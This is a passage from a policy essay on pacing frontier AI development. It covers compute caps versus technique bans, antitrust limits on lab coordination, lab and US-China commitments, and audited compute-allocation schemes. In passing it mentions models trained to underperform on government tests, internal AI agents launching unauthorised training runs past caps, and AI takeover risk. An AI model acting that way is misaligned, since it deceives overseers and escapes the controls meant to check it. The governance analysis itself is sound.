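That is a reason to be only somewhat more optimistic about AI. Many of the abandoned projects would have taken years to produce results, with nothing to sell in the meantime, and a single institution could often cancel them. AI companies can sell each new model, and if one company stops, several others can continue.

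### Do inputs hold while techniques leak?

The history supports this pattern only loosely. The Montreal Protocol is the best example of an input restraint that held, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is the worst failure of a ban on a kind of weapon. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers but not what each missile carried, both fitted more missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). But North Korea built a bomb despite the controls on nuclear material. The ABM Treaty kept several kinds of missile defence out of service for 30 years, and the DNA moratorium lasted as long as it was meant to.

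Two other conditions better explain why some restraints held: outsiders could see a breach, and the parties lost little by complying. The ABM Treaty met both, and so did the Montreal Protocol, though a breach involving CFC-11 took time to detect. The Biological Weapons Convention met neither for the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons and could hide them. SALT I met both for launchers, but partly by leaving out the technique that each side valued most.

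AI chips meet the first condition, visibility, much better than AI methods do. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre, but they can't see a model's architecture without the developer's cooperation. Bans on methods may do better on the second condition, because a tight compute cap severely restricts every developer, while a ban on one architecture may restrict them only slightly. The record therefore favours limits on chips because they are easier to inspect, but it gives much less assurance that rivals would accept a limit tight enough to matter.

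Historians miss breaches that nobody discovered, so the record makes agreements look more effective than they were, just as it understates restraint when abandoned technologies leave no trace. Undiscovered breaches are easiest to hide under a technique ban. In 1978, three years after it took effect, the Biological Weapons Convention had no confirmed violations.

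## Who has to agree, and does the law let them?

Even a restraint that inspectors can check achieves little if an important developer never joins. How many parties an agreement needs depends on what it restrains and on whether companies or governments sign it. Antitrust law may also forbid American companies from making such a deal among themselves.

### How many parties does each measure need?

Making advanced AI chips requires every stage of the supply chain, so a coalition that controls even one stage can restrict the supply of new chips. But it would want the support of all the main supplier governments: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Any of them might otherwise help a customer replace the stage the coalition withholds. The coalition would also need China, which has its own chipmakers. So six governments could administer a cap on large training runs.

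A technique restraint has no such bottleneck. A developer can adopt a method without buying anything from the parties, so every developer near the frontier has to agree. Suppose Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all promise to avoid an architecture, and each thinks every other company has a 95% chance of complying. The chance that all four of a company's rivals comply is 81%, above the 75% needed in the stag hunt. If DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers also have to comply, the chance falls to 70%, and a rational company uses the architecture.

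Governments could reduce the number of parties that have to agree by turning the restraint into law. The United States and China together could bind all eight of these companies.

| Measure | Parties needed | What an outsider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on large training runs | United States, China and four other supplier governments | Train on chips it already has |
| Technique restraint agreed by companies | Every developer near the frontier, perhaps eight | Use the technique |
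| Technique restraint set by law | United States and China, at first | Use the technique |
| Limits on American developers only | United States | Carry on as before |

Control over chips therefore doesn't by itself reduce the number of parties. Its advantage is the power it gives the parties over those who refuse to sign.

A single government can also restrict computing power without a foreign supplier's consent. According to DT Next, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that governments could limit data centres' access to electricity and water. A government that did this would slow only the data centres in its own country.

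### How soon does an outsider matter?

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight and Chinese models were about four months behind the leading models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so a single developer outside an agreement can supply everybody, including companies in countries that signed it.

If outsiders are only four months behind, members of an agreement have little room to give up a technique that makes training much more efficient. At the frontier, training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective training compute rises about 15-fold a year, or 2.5-fold in four months. An outsider four months behind could catch up by adopting a forbidden technique that made its training 2.5 times as efficient. This rough figure is close to the earlier guess that coordination would fail above a threefold advantage. Banning a technique that improves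 efficiency by 10% would barely affect the ranking.

An outsider would catch up more slowly if it relied on copying the leaders. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States leads China by 4–8 months in raw capabilities, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That is twice as long as Scher and colleagues guessed. The paper argues that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

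### Can rival companies legally agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, regardless of the companies' reasons.

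Agreements to limit output usually belong to that group. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), by a lawyer at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that a coordinated pause is, in form, a promise among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court that saw it as a bare limit on output could condemn it without considering the danger from AI.

The rule of reason might not protect the companies either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had bought nothing. But a company's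 lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and treble damages, which are three times the plaintiffs' proven loss.

The companies' legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a contract to stop, the risk of per se treatment is high. If each company contracts separately with the same auditor, the risk falls in between, because one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

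According to game theory, rivals trust a restraint more if it includes firm commitments, notification, inspections and penalties for cheating. But those features would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint ventures from antitrust liability. It requires courts to judge joint research and production by the rule of reason, and it limits damages to plaintiffs' actual losses if the companies notified the government of the venture. But it doesn't cover promises that restrict what a member researches outside the venture, unless the restriction protects trade secrets. Companies could probably use the Act for a joint laboratory that studied how to monitor recurrent models, but probably not for a promise never to build such models. The law firm Holland & Knight says such laws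 protect pacing agreements only partially.

### The smog case

The United States has sued companies before over an alleged agreement about a technology. In January 1969, the Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of conspiring to eliminate competition in equipment that reduces air pollution from cars. The alleged conspiracy covered research, manufacture, installation and patent purchases, according to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969).

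Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the federal government had itself encouraged carmakers to work together on air pollution. The Justice Department claimed that they had cooperated to hold back pollution-control equipment, with delays going back to 1953.

No court decided whether this was true. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment. The companies then settled, refusing any clause that admitted liability, and the judge approved the settlement in October 1969. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* records that the plaintiffs in later private lawsuits conceded they weren't trying to prove any specific delay.

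The case is therefore good evidence of what the government may object to, but not of what the law forbids. The revised settlement, *Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982), barred the carmakers from agreeing to delay pollution controls or to restrain one another's decisions about when to install them. It allowed lawful joint research and any agreement the government approved in writing. By analogy, AI companies could develop monitoring tools together but would take a risk by agreeing on when to adopt or release a new kind of model.

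The analogy is imperfect because the carmakers allegedly delayed a technology that protected the public, while AI developers would be delaying one they considered dangerous. But given the *Professional Engineers* decision, the developers couldn't count on a court to take that difference into account.

### Which restraint is legally safer?

A joint cap on compute looks legally riskier for companies than a narrow technique restraint, because it directly limits how much each company can produce. An agreement among chipmakers to make fewer chips would limit output even more plainly. A rule against opaque recurrence would still let every developer train models of any size and release them at any time. Companies could present it as a quality standard that lets customers check how a model reached its answer, which is at least an argument that the rule improves products.

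That argument would be weaker if the technique were valuable, because customers could say the ban had denied them a cheaper model. With a large monitorability tax, they could claim larger losses. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also places discussions of technical standards, training investment and release dates close to the legal line. It treats sharing information about vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse as closer to sharing information about cybersecurity threats, which federal agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to break the law.

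| What companies do | Legal risk without a new law |
|---|---|
| Pause or admit evaluators by their own separate decisions | Low |
| Share technical information about incidents and vulnerabilities | Low if they leave out business plans |
| Promise together not to use one architecture | Uncertain, and higher if the architecture is much cheaper |
| Contract separately with one auditor that can trigger pauses | Moderate to high |
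| Promise together to pause or to cap training compute | High |

Some lawyers think companies have more freedom than they claim. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the firm V&E argues that several existing routes let companies work together on safety, with varying degrees of protection.

### What can the government change?

Congress could remove most of the legal problem. If a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold, Felstead writes, they would be obeying the law, not conspiring. The same would be true of limits on chips, which governments already impose through export controls. So a technique restraint has a legal advantage only when companies act without a government mandate.

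Informal encouragement from officials gives companies much less legal protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise petrol prices and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave the companies no immunity.

Short of a statute, the government can do more than encourage an agreement. The antitrust agencies can publish guidance, or the Justice Department can issue a business review letter saying whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that a company has described. Neither stops private plaintiffs or states from suing, though judges may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts asked about a coordinated slowdown opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One contributor doubted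 that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition.

Officials have been unenthusiastic about the industry's requests. Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, said in September that he was considering new guidance and would meet any frontier lab that asked. No lab had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way for big companies to keep out smaller ones. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by 7 October companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

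On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. Amodei had written that some coordination would need an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew coordinating could break antitrust law. These claims are unproven, but if acknowledging the need for a waiver can be used as evidence against companies, they have a reason to say less in public about any plan to slow down.

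### What have the companies promised?

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened the main promise in its safety policy, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

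A developer in a stag hunt would behave this way, but Anthropic gives up nothing under its conditional promise until somebody builds a system to verify it. In July, executives from several companies endorsed developing verification tools by signing *Pacing the Frontier*.

The promises became more concrete in September, when Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, including offices, badges and company laptops. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same and did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. OpenAI signed its first agreements in November. Holland & Knight notes that this step requires no coordination between competitors. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution objects that such auditing remains under the companies' control until they make firm public commitments.

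On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It calls on each company to monitor its models' capabilities, give an internal team the power to verify its controls, submit to an external auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post from AI Central, the text is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout and names no auditors, deadlines or penalties.

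The accord limits neither compute nor any technique, even though Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, signed it. It says that its measures may eventually make sense as law. AI Central sees this as the accord's real value to the companies, because they would have written rules that they already follow and that smaller rivals would have to pay to meet. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes a similar objection to pacing in general. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, argues that a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. These critics compete with the large labs or distrust them, but their objection matters for any restraint, because a developer that thinks an agreement exists to keep it small has little reason to join.

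ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, citing Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can hold back a product when it sees a problem, without an agreement. Acting alone is also the legally safest course, but it doesn't help a company that fears losing customers while it waits.

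### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Trump opposes international limits more firmly. In November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's name for AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it".

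He has nevertheless agreed to talk to China. In September, the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and opening a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

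Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The U.S. Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a broader account, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

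Neither account mentions a limit on training compute or on any method of building AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. An incident channel could still help later, because two governments that already report accidents to each other could use it to raise a suspected breach.

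### Should the United States start alone?

The AI Futures Project's Plan A puts an international agreement before serious domestic regulation. After the employees' statement in July, the same group argued that the United States might do better to start with domestic regulation. Unlike international limits, domestic limits don't require another government to agree on rules and auditors, although some versions would require Congress to act.

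The group gives several reasons why this needn't let China take the lead. China might follow, because it also wants AI development to be safe. If it didn't, the United States would still learn how to run such a system and could offer to extend it later. American restraint would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new algorithms to steal. And American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so racing ahead might only give China better models to steal. Time spent on security could lengthen the American lead.

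The case against the United States slowing down alone is that its lead of a few months is small and would be hard to recover. The AI Futures Project says the country could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, but that works only if Washington notices in time. If China kept its best models secret and American intelligence learned of them five months late, a four-month lead would already be gone. The group thinks domestic pacing can gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or possibly decades. In an example with illustrative numbers, its preferred domestic regime cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%, which is still appallingly high.

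Both sides of this argument tend to discuss a complete halt, but a partial slowdown would use up the lead much more slowly. If China would need 12 months to make up a lead of 4–8 months, its developers must progress at one to two thirds of their normal pace while the Americans stand still. With a six-month lead and China at half its normal pace, the lead lasts 12 months if American companies halt, but 24 months if they continue at a quarter of their normal pace, because the gap then closes half as fast. The 24-month estimate is somewhat optimistic, since Chinese developers would have new American models to copy and would probably speed up.

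The main disagreement is about how much China depends on American AI work, which outsiders can't measure well. If China depends on it heavily, the United States can slow down considerably before losing its lead. Even a moderate slowdown will soon need China's agreement if that dependence is weak. Staff at the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, though all of them would begin a moderate trial.

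Whichever side is right about China, starting with a federal law would let American companies slow down together without a private agreement that a court might strike down. The United States would need such a law anyway to make those companies obey a treaty.

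## Are there workable measures between a compute cap and a technique ban?

A law that made American AI companies slow down together would still have to specify what they must do less of. It could cap the size of training runs, forbid certain architectures, or limit the share of computing power each company uses to make AI more capable. Under the third option, companies could buy as many chips as they liked and use any method, but most of their chips would have to serve customers or do safety work.

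Larsen and Dean (2026), both of the AI Futures Project, offer a detailed plan of this kind in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They published quickly because they think the situation is urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

### How would companies account for their compute?

The plan starts with "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which a company reports how it uses its chips and an outsider checks the report. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the steps in the website version, published under the same title.

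1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. For a research job, the log also points to the code, the datasets and any AI agent that launched the job. For a customer's query, it records the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trains on the exchange.
2. The company converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, because newer chips do more work per hour.
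3. AI classifiers and human reviewers decide which jobs contributed to capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more capable. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle.
4. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 projects, picked at random, that it classified as something other than capabilities research.
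5. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure, which lists any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

The random sample would make large-scale mislabelling risky. If 5% of the compute in the exempt projects really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 79% chance of including some of it, and two samples would have a 95% chance. This helps only if a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

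Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where a false statement has consequences. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial filings. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* gives this idea some support, even though it is skeptical of almost everything Anthropic says about slowing down. Anthropic says it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The blogger objects that no outsider can check the dates, but still believes Anthropic delayed something, because its share prospectus mentioned a delay and a false prospectus carries legal risk.

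### How much would moving the compute achieve?

Once auditors can verify the figures, companies would shift compute away from capabilities research. This is Larsen and Dean's example:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer exchanges used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
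| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

About 70% of the compute taken from capabilities research would go to customers. The company would do research more slowly but could earn more from its existing models, so complying would cost it less than switching the chips off.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems improving AI) by a year. They think a year most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the time to set up something more durable, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A or an agreement like MIRI's.

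A percentage cap also permits more research compute as a company buys chips. If a company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the capacity of AI chips sold each quarter grows, a company that had cut its research share from 66% to 15% would regain its original amount of research compute in about 19 months. It would still have far less than it would have had without the cap.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company with a strong reason to cheat could defeat the basic accounting method. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21% for capabilities research. That is 40% more than the rule allows, but less than a third of the original 66%. Both the 6% and the one-year delay are the proposers' own estimates, and no company has tested them under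 a binding cap.

### What counts as capabilities research?

Someone still has to decide which research makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The clearest cases are experiments to improve algorithms or data, producing or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. They admit that a precise definition is hard and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use exempt compute in ways that greatly advance capabilities.

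The wording is ambiguous because exempt research is defined as having "minimal" effects on capabilities. A project with a tiny positive effect fits the descriptions of both exempt and restricted research.

Suppose a safety team studies a model's internals to learn whether it deceives its users, and discovers that developers can skip part of the training computation. If the company's next model trains 10% faster as a result, the project counts as capabilities research. But nobody could have known that when the team began, and the company may already have reported months of the work as safety research. An auditor could check the log to see whether a later training run used the shortcut, and reclassify the project if it did. To avoid reclassification, a cautious company might count all such research as capabilities work from the start, but its safety teams would then have to compete for a share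 of the 15%.

Or suppose engineers find a way to generate text with half the computing power. They do it to serve customers more cheaply, which the plan encourages. But developers also train reasoning models by having them generate huge numbers of attempts at problems, so the same software reduces the computing power needed for that training. Under Larsen and Dean's dividing line, this project also counts as capabilities work. That seems right, since the company could otherwise do more research without raising its reported share. It could also use the savings on serving customers as an excuse to classify the project as customer service.

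A ban on research would cause the same disputes, but mistakes would do more harm. A reviewer who misjudged a project would either block useful work or let forbidden work through. Under a cap, the same mistake only changes how much of its allowance the company has left.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested a way to avoid most of these judgements. A company would have to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research and publish the code and results, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Auditors would mainly check that the company had published everything required. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would be funding work that its rivals could also use.

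Publishing the interpretability team's shortcut removes the private advantage but not the speed-up, since every developer could then use it. The group also warns that companies might keep their best code out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to frontier models. The group would start with a minimum of about 5% and raise it, perhaps to 25%, if the results were good.

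### Limiting AI's part in AI research

A narrower approach targets the use of AI to do AI research. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR thought AI doing AI research probably explained most of the acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

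*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of limit. Under a freeze, companies can't use any model above a fixed capability level for AI research. Under a lag, they can use only models above a minimum age. In August, the AI Futures Project's best guess for the lag was nine months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day lag, which exempts safety, alignment and security work. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

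The effect of a lag depends on how fast AI assistance is improving. The table shows how fast a company subject to a lag could do research, compared with one using its newest model, if better assistance doubled research speed every year or every two months. The figures are illustrative and leave out that slower research would also slow the improvement in assistance.

| Lag | Speed doubles every 12 months | Speed doubles every 2 months |
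|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 97% | 85% |
| 90 days | 84% | 36% |
| 9 months | 59% | 4% |

A lag therefore has little effect if AI improves research slowly and a large effect if an intelligence explosion is under way. The AI Futures Project thinks people who doubt that such an explosion is coming might accept the rule because they expect it to change little. With a long enough lag, the public would also get new models before the company's own researchers did.

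An auditor can easily check a model's training date, but also has to read what the model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Exemptions for safety work bring back the problem of definition. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself and that nobody outside the company can check the 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators might be able to check the wait, but they would still need a rule for what is exempt.

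A model's age is also an incomplete guide to what it can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that rules about models become less effective as more progress comes from outside the base model. A company could make a nine-month-old model more capable by giving it better tools or more computing power for each answer. The company could also use a rival's newer public model for its research, unless the lag also applied to customers.

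People who want a slowdown disagree about whether to limit compute or the internal use of new models first. Hubinger prefers blocking internal use, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments. elifland and romeo think compute caps are about as good or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap would slow research immediately, while limits on internal use would have more effect later. If one were much easier to pass, they would support that one.

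AI agents also make auditing harder. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that companies build tools to detect internal agents that start unauthorised training runs. Without such tools, a company could break its own cap and no employee would know.

### Customer minimums and risk limits

The AI Futures Project's August proposals also include a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Auditors would check how the compute was used, and could also use bandwidth limits like those proposed for treaty inspections. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests limiting the data entering and leaving each server rack to about 100 kilobytes a second, roughly five times the input its author estimates Google's text services need. But such a limit wouldn't distinguish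 a customer's question from an instruction to one of the company's own research agents, since both use inference.

A longer-lasting version would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities research would. Auditors would check how companies divide their compute, and the government would test internal models and adjust the minimums if progress was still too fast.

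A company could get around the customer minimum by selling compute to a friendly firm that did AI research and shared the results. It could also train its models to do badly on the government's tests. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on AI research tasks and looking for hidden ability. The evaluators would need access to unreleased models, because the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is much harder to see in public models alone.

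Another weakness of a constant share, which the group acknowledges, is that most of the delay it produces comes while AI is still relatively weak. Delay is worth more when models are stronger and more dangerous. A rule on the age of research models would instead slow progress less at first and more later.

The group would prefer a limit on risk, if governments could make it work. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given period causes an existential catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates and could require each company to stay below, say, 1% a month. A company might then choose a safer architecture, even one that was ten times less efficient, to lower its measured risk. The government would get the benefit of restricting a technique without having to name it.

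The number is the group's estimate of how much danger a country acting alone might have to accept. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40% in about 17 months. Assessors would have little evidence for such estimates, companies would press them for lower ones, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Shares of compute are a cruder measure, but they leave less room for favouritism.

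### Could the other measures work without compute accounts?

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every measure short of switching off the chips needs verified accounts of how companies use their compute. Without them, a company could obey a rule in the data centres that auditors can see and break it elsewhere. A company could evade a ban on opaque recurrence in the same way.

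Lifland also warns against delaying only training runs, because better methods would accumulate during the delay. If efficiency triples each year, a run that starts six weeks late can use methods that are roughly 14% more efficient.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, proposes making evasion harder by combining a hard cap on a company's total research compute, a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs. If a company hid part of its research budget, the limit on single runs would still apply. Governments could tighten or relax all three as evidence came in.

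### Doubts from outside the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project produced most of the estimates above, so outside criticism is particularly useful. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, agrees that limits on inputs are easy to measure but calls them "fairly easy to game". He would combine them with safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and with limits on how much progress they can make at a time.

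Leicht also mentions Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that Meta might move compute from research to inference. He adds that cynics might note Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. A cap set at the same percentage for every company would therefore hurt those with strong research teams more.

Limiting the speed of progress directly might be fairer but is hard to do. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants such a limit but doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one, according to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*.

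In its August 2026 report, the think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for automated research that poses severe risks and encouraging companies that cross one to shift resources to safety and useful applications. Waiting for evidence before moving any compute would avoid most of the burden if the danger never appeared, but it would leave very little time to respond if progress sped up sharply. IFP also asks how long policymakers would have to decide.

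The auditors are another weak point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of assurance, from a review over a limited period to continuous checks that can withstand deception. It finds that even the best current outside assessments of AI lack features standard in other industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. A binding compute cap would need something close to the highest level. Anthropic gave METR non-public information but redacted so much of the published report that, as one of its co-founders accepts, others will find it harder to check.

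### How do these measures do on the five tests?

| Test | Cap on the share of compute for capabilities research | Freeze or lag on AI used for research | Limit on assessed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Chip-hours are clear, "capabilities research" isn't | A model's age is clear, "AI research" isn't | Depends on expert judgement |
| Detection | Within weeks on logged chips, poor on hidden ones | Auditors must read what models are doing | Assessors may miss a danger until too late |
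| Cost of compliance | Slower research, partly offset by more customers | Low now, very high if AI starts improving itself fast | Falls as a company becomes safer |
| Substitutes | Mislabelled projects, outside compute | Better tools for old models, rivals' models | Few, unless companies can sway the assessors |
| Who must join | Every developer near the frontier | Every developer near the frontier | Every developer near the frontier |

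Violations of a compute share would be the easiest to detect, because chip-hours leave records and the disclosures would come every few weeks. A lag is the easiest to accept today, but the temptation to break it grows just as it starts to matter. If research runs at 4% of its potential speed, a company that secretly uses its newest model gains far more than it would by cheating now. Either measure would need fast audits in place before an intelligence explosion began.

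Companies would also lose ground to developers who didn't join. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6–7 months behind American ones, and would be 13–14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. It cites an IFP estimate that the top American developers have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. At that rate, each halving of compute sets a developer back roughly three months. Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 20% of compute would set the Americans back five or six months if Chinese companies didn't change their own shares.

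ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. The remaining lead could be small, since IFP estimates that Chinese developers already recover about half of the 13 months by distilling American models. Withholding finished models from the public would protect the lead better, because Chinese developers would have less to copy, but it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies.

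## Which measures should be pursued jointly, and in what order?

A coalition could in principle cap training compute, audit how companies use their chips, restrict research and forbid opaque architectures all at once. But negotiators have limited time and goodwill, so they have to choose what to pursue first. Some people would start with limits on chips, and others with bans on techniques. Some think either kind of measure is nearly useless without the other, and some want no joint restraint at all.

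### Starting with chips

If negotiators can secure only one agreement, it should cover as much as possible. Banning techniques one at a time would require a new round of talks for each, whereas a limit on computing power would restrain them all to some degree. The limit would also cover most of the world's capacity if just the United States and China signed. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%.

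Arms control offers a precedent for first restricting what outsiders can detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains that other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance but not underground ones. By the same reasoning, governments could limit large data centres now, before they can inspect algorithms.

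Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could use compute limits to prevent anyone from building potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, which he considers the most valuable years for extra safety research. He doubts the limits would hold for decades. If the leading developer paused, a rogue project with 1% of its compute could catch up in about four and a half years through better algorithms alone.

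The case for limiting chips first is therefore good for someone who wants to gain a few years, but it doesn't remove the drawbacks of a tight cap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", even though he wants it to slow down.

### Starting with techniques

Rivals give up much less by banning a specific technique than by limiting computing power. If no one has yet built a product with the technique, they lose only what it might have earned.

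The first agreement could also involve only a few developers, because only those near the frontier can exploit a demanding new architecture immediately. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier. If each thought the other had a 95% chance of complying, their confidence would be well above the 75% that the stag hunt requires. A pact between the two companies would last only until others caught up, but it could begin soon.

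One company could begin alone. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. Such a company can define the pause by its own teams and projects, then adapt the definition as others join. A developer could adopt an architecture rule in the same way, because it knows which of its own designs use recurrence and would not first need a definition that fits every other company.

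Supporters of small agreements hope they will lead to larger ones. The Korea Times outlines a path from voluntary pledges between labs to binding rules and an international enforcement body. Its precedent is a November 2024 agreement between Washington and Beijing not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Progress has been slow. Two years later, the two governments had added only a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

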